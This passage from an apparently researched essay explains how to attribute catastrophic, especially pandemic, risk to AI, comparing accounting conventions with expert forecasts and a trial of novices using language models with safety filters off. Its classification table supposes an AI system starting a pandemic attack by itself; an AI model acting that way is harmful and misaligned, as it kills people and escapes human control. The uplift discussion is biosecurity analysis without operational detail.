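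Forecasters could easily confuse the same two questions about AI. Suppose that without AI, attackers would have released a pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity, but with AI's help they made one that killed everyone. The existential catastrophe is entirely attributable to AI, since it would not have happened otherwise, but only 90 percent of the deaths are.

### Records and tested models

Climate scientists estimate human influence on the climate without a second Earth for comparison, so the lack of one does not rule out estimating the fraction of catastrophic risk due to AI. But they have two kinds of evidence that AI forecasters lack.

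Barnes and colleagues had a long record of similar events. They could use daily temperatures back to 1931 and 20 years of deaths, during which Britain had many hot days of varying severity. There is no such record for existential catastrophes, because nobody would be left to use it. Data on smaller disasters help somewhat, but forecasters would have to guess how much worse than past ones a pandemic must be before civilisation fails to recover.

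The other is a physical model that scientists can test. Allen and colleagues scaled the simulated effect of human influence up and down, and kept only the versions that fitted European summers over the twentieth century. Barnes and colleagues' climate model estimated that heat like that of June 2026 comes about once in 26 years, and they could check this against an estimate of once in 20 years from weather data, a test the model could have failed. Forecasters have no equations for how AI developers, attackers and governments behave, so they have to estimate both P₀ and P₁ by judgement. Experiments can measure how much AI helps people with particular laboratory tasks, but nobody can try out the many later steps in a catastrophe.

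Even with this evidence, the climate results are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the June deaths runs from 22 to 53 percent. Barnes and colleagues' best estimates of how much more likely very extreme heat has become since 1976 range from about 20 to about 250 times, depending on the data. Forecasters who gave AI's share of the risk to the nearest percentage point would be claiming more precision than the climate scientists have.

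A fraction can still be more reliable than the probabilities behind it. Allen and colleagues note that scientists will always have a poor idea of how rare an extreme summer is, but in their analysis an error that shifted both climates equally left the ratio of P₀ to P₁ unchanged. Some errors in AI forecasts could cancel too. In the imagined futures, pathogens play a part in 65 catastrophes with AI and 25 without it, so AI accounts for 62 percent of pandemic risk. If civilisation were half as likely to collapse after any pandemic as assumed, both numbers would halve and the fraction would still be 62 percent. An error about how much AI helps attackers would not cancel, because it would change only the number of catastrophes with AI.

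## AI and pathogens under each convention

The hardest number for forecasters to guess in the imagined futures is probably how much AI helps people who want to make a pathogen. Since 2025 researchers have tried to estimate this, first by asking experts and then by running an experiment. Their results concern epidemics and laboratory work rather than the end of civilisation, but they provide real estimates on which to try out the conventions.

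### A fivefold rise in epidemic risk

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. They repeated the estimate under thirteen assumptions about what large language models would be able to do by early 2026, and also considered some possible safeguards.

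| What the experts assumed | Median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

In the last row, developers keep their best models private and make them harder to trick into giving forbidden answers, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The generalists' answers were similar to the experts'.

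The first two rows are enough to calculate an attributable fraction for AI:

(1.5 − 0.3) ÷ 1.5 = 80 percent

By this estimate, four out of five such epidemics would not happen if AI lacked the virologists' skill. The third row gives 76 percent. The safeguards would prevent 0.85 of the 1.25 percentage points, or 68 percent of the risk. AI would account for more than a quarter of the 0.4 percent that remains. Checks on DNA orders would also stop some attackers who never used AI, so a world with those checks and no AI would have a risk below 0.3 percent.

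*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) reports a similar result for a narrower danger, epidemics started by one person or a very small group. In Righetti's model, AI that could coach these people in both laboratory work and planning would raise the annual risk from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, so AI's fraction would be 85 percent. Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent, which make the fraction 83 percent. In the model, AI multiplies the number of people able to produce a virus by about eleven but the risk by only seven, because Righetti thinks most of the additional people are less likely than trained biologists to try.

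The fractions are similar, but the estimates of the risks are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent a year. The two projects also aren't fully independent, since the Forecasting Research Institute helped Righetti with a survey.

### One forecast, five answers

Suppose the 80 percent figure is right, people start all of these epidemics, and AI prevents none that would otherwise happen. Of every 100 epidemics, 80 would not happen without AI, the other 20 would, and none would happen without a pathogen. The conventions assign AI very different shares of the same forecast risk.

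| Convention | AI's part | Pathogens' part |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause, by weapon | 0 | 100 |
| Single cause, by starting event | 0 | 100 |
| Any contribution | 80 to 100 | 100 |
| What would vanish without the cause | 80 | 100 |
| Apportioned share | 40 | 60 |

The starting-event convention assigns none of the epidemics to AI because people start all of them, and a budget with no row for attackers counts these epidemics under pandemics. AI's figure under the any-contribution convention is a range because attackers in the 20 epidemics that don't require AI might still use it. The apportioned-share convention splits the 80 epidemics that require both AI and a pathogen equally between the two, and assigns the other 20 to pathogens.

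A minister who asked how much of this risk comes from AI could therefore get any answer from none to all of it, even if everyone agrees about what will happen.

### Weaknesses of the 80 percent figure

The calculation divides one median by another, which can give a result that hardly any forecaster believes. Suppose three forecasters' estimates rise from 0.1 to 1.5 percent, from 0.3 to 0.4 percent, and from 2 to 2.5 percent when AI has the capability. The medians are 0.3 and 1.5 percent, as in the real survey, and they give a fraction of 80 percent. The forecasters' own fractions are 93, 25 and 20 percent, with a median of 25 percent.

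The experts also gave the baseline of 0.3 percent without assuming anything about AI's progress, so it isn't an estimate for a world without AI and should include some risk from futures in which AI gains the capability. An expert who thought this had a 10 percent chance of happening by early 2026 would get 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 percentage points from those futures, half of the baseline. The risk in the other futures would be 0.15 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.17 percent, and AI's fraction would rise to 89 percent. An error in the opposite direction is also possible, because an AI that matched the virologists so early would probably have other new abilities by 2028, and the experts may have included the danger from those.

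A more basic limit is the size of the epidemics in the forecast. A death toll of 100,000 is about one person in 80,000 worldwide. At a constant 1.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century would be 78 percent, while Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Civilisation would survive nearly all the epidemics in the forecast, and AI's fraction may be different for the few it would not survive.

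Righetti's estimates suggest that AI's fraction of the deaths might be higher for worse epidemics. The expected number of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if AI coaches people, which makes AI's fraction 86 percent. If AI also helps people find dangerous new viruses, the number rises to 50,000 and the fraction to 96 percent. But a pathogen that could end civilisation might require a government programme whose scientists need less help from AI.

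AI's fraction also depends on the length of the period. Without AI, an annual risk of 0.3 percent gives a 26 percent chance of at least one epidemic in a century, compared with 78 percent with AI. AI's fraction is therefore 67 percent over a century, while the same annual risks give 80 percent over a single year.

The last problem appeared within months. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested this in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. The two organisations thought AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen capabilities, answering long questions about biological threats well.

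If the conditional forecasts were a good guide, experts should then have raised their estimates to about 1.5 percent. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 percent. Their question was slightly broader because it also covered outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The panel was made up of different people from the earlier one, and some may not have known about o3's result. They may also have doubted that a model with a high score on a written test would help an attacker much in a real laboratory.

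A quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

### The Active Site trial

An experiment can supply an observed comparison group without AI, which the forecasts lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates.

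The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone and with minimal instructions on tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. They worked with a safe virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

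Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, or 5.2 percent, compared with 5 of the 76 people without it, or 6.6 percent. The relative risk of success was therefore 0.79. Because everyone in the AI group was exposed, the attributable fraction is

(0.79 − 1) ÷ 0.79 = −27 percent

This would mean that AI prevented some people from succeeding, but nine successes are far too few to show that. The 95 percent interval for the relative risk runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI's fraction could be anywhere from very negative to 62 percent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

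Hong and colleagues also combined evidence from all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), which corresponds to an attributable fraction of 24 percent (interval −45 to 57 percent). People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

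These fractions are about successful novices, so they can't simply replace the 80 percent for epidemics. A successful novice would still need a dangerous pathogen, the wish to use it and a way to avoid getting caught. AI could also help experts more than novices, or the reverse.

One of the trial's researchers warned in an article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that such experiments may underestimate how much AI can help people who have time to learn to use it well. For example, about 40 percent of the AI group never gave the models a picture of their work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI did much better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts, but they worked on computers, not at a laboratory bench.

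The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But only 29 of the 56 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Success among these 29 was 41 percent, about twice the rate among all 56. Many of the others had received bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

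This makes the trial much weaker evidence that AI cannot help novices today. It is still good evidence that test scores alone poorly predicted how much AI helped novices in 2025.

### How the forecasters revised their estimates

Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was 12 percent completing the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, and the superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 percent.

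After learning the results, 65 of the 77 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Combining the new baseline of 0.2 percent with the old 1.5 percent would be a mistake. AI's fraction would rise from 80 to 87 percent just because AI had turned out to be less useful than forecasters expected. The same news would presumably have lowered the 1.5 percent as well, but a different panel produced that figure and did not revise it.

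The panel's other answers allow a better calculation. Parry and colleagues asked the panel what the risk would be if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got certain results.

| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median outbreak risk | Fraction due to AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 57% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 77% |

The last column uses the first row as the comparison world. That row is closer to what the fraction requires than the 2025 study's baseline is, because AI gives novices no advantage in it. But AI still exists there and could help skilled people, so the row does not describe a world without AI.

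The panel did not expect either of the larger effects. Its median forecast for success with AI was 7 percent in a trial repeated in 2026 and 11 percent in one repeated in 2030. If the risk rises in a straight line between the first two rows of the table, those success rates would correspond to risks of 0.34 and 0.42 percent, and AI's fraction would be 12 and 29 percent.

The 2025 study implies an AI share of 80 percent, and the later survey implies roughly 12 to 29 percent. Most of the difference comes from what the forecasters assumed AI could do. The later panel made its forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice, so the lower range is probably out of date.

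### Four cases that forecasters have to classify

Some forecasting questions are about catastrophes caused by AI, so forecasters have to decide which pandemics count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four language models forecast the chance that a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their median was 8.5 percent for all causes and 6 percent for catastrophes with AI as the "proximate cause". A panel of human experts gave 4.2 and 2 percent. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the experts' question as one about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI".

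Dividing the second figure by the first gives AI 71 percent of the risk using the models' figures and 48 percent using the experts'. Neither result is an attributable fraction, because a catastrophe can need AI without AI being its direct or proximate cause. "Proximate" also has two meanings. In everyday use it means the nearest cause, which in a pandemic is the pathogen. In law it means a cause close enough to the harm to make somebody liable, which could include an AI system that planned the attack.

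The table classifies four kinds of pandemic under each convention. A question mark means that the answer depends on details the description leaves open.

| Case | By weapon | By starting event | Contributing causes | Removing which cause prevents it | AI's apportioned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system starts an attack by itself | Pandemics | AI | AI and pathogen | AI; pathogens (?) | Half, or all |
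| A person attacks with AI's help | Pandemics | Pandemics (?) | AI (?) and pathogen | Pathogens; AI (?) | Half, or none |
| An AI-designed organism escapes by accident | Pandemics | Pandemics (?) | AI and pathogen | Pathogens; AI (?) | Half, or none |
| An AI failure worsens a natural pandemic | Pandemics | Pandemics | AI (?) and pathogen | Pathogens; AI (?) | Half, or none |

When an AI system starts the attack, the only doubt is whether it could have caused the catastrophe another way. If it could, the catastrophe would still have happened without pathogens, and AI's apportioned share would be all of it instead of half.

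When a person attacks with AI's help, the starting event is attributed to the attacker unless the AI system proposed the attack. AI counts as a contributing cause only if it made a difference. Whether removing AI would prevent the attack depends on the attacker's own skill. In the 2025 forecast, taken at face value, removing AI would prevent 80 of 100 such epidemics, so AI's share would be half of each of those 80 and none of the other 20.

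Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, writes that scientists have recently shown that AI can help produce new viruses, so an accidental escape is no longer a purely imaginary case. The obvious starting event is the escape, just as WHO treats a bus accident as the underlying cause of a death without asking who designed the bus. But if researchers asked for a harmless organism and the AI system designed a dangerous one by mistake, there is a good case for starting the chain with that mistake, because the same leak would have hurt nobody if the design had been right.

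Removing AI might not prevent an escape if the laboratory would have handled something equally dangerous anyway. AI could also increase the number of accidents just by speeding up research. If it doubled the number of dangerous organisms in laboratories, and each was as likely to escape as before, half the escapes would be attributable to AI, even if nobody could identify which ones.

In the fourth case, health officials rely on an AI system to watch for outbreaks, and it misses a new disease for a month. The pandemic starts in nature, so the first two columns are easy to fill in. AI contributes only if the month's delay made the pandemic worse.

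It is harder to establish what the officials would have done without AI. Removing AI prevents the catastrophe if experienced staff would have noticed the disease, but changes nothing if nobody would have been watching, even though a working AI system would have prevented the catastrophe. The same difficulty arises when a ventilator fails and the patient dies. The patient would have lived with a working ventilator but died without any ventilator, so the failure caused the death only in comparison with a working one.

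Parry and colleagues' question about human-caused outbreaks divides the four cases in yet another way. Their definition covers deliberate and accidental releases, so it includes the second and third cases but not the natural pandemic. It is unclear whether an attack that an AI system started by itself would count as "human-caused".

### The imagined futures side by side

The invented example has no such gaps, because it specifies who starts each catastrophe and what conditions it requires. The conventions still give four different figures for AI in the same 100 catastrophes, and a budget with a separate row for joint catastrophes gives a fifth set of numbers.

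| Convention | AI | Pathogens | Both | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cause, by weapon | 35 | 65 | no row | 100 |
| Single cause, by starting event | 45 | 55 | no row | 100 |
| Apportioned share | 55 | 45 | no row | 100 |
| What would vanish without the cause | 75 | 65 | no row | 140 |
| Three rows | 35 (AI only) | 25 (pathogen only) | 40 | 100 |

In a world without AI, 25 catastrophes would remain, but a reader who saw the figure of 35 without its label might think that 65 would. Readers might make the same mistake with the 35 in the three-row version if somebody quoted it without the word "only".

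The figure of 45 leaves out 30 catastrophes that people start with AI's help, some of which safeguards against misuse could prevent. A regulator who relies on that figure could wrongly conclude that AI companies have no influence over the other 55 catastrophes.

The figure of 55 comes from splitting the 40 joint catastrophes equally, which puts it exactly halfway between 35 and 75. All three figures rest on the same estimate of the risk, so 55 is no more cautious than the others, though a reader who saw them together might take it for a moderate estimate.

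A health minister given the figure of 75 might subtract it from 100 and conclude that work on pathogens could prevent at most 25 catastrophes, when it could prevent up to 65.

Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. The 100 catastrophes are out of 1,000 futures, so a forecaster who counted by weapon would report a 3.5 percent risk from AI. A year later, another forecaster might count the catastrophes that would not have happened without AI and report 7.5 percent. A newspaper could then announce that the risk from AI had more than doubled, although none of the 1,000 futures had changed.
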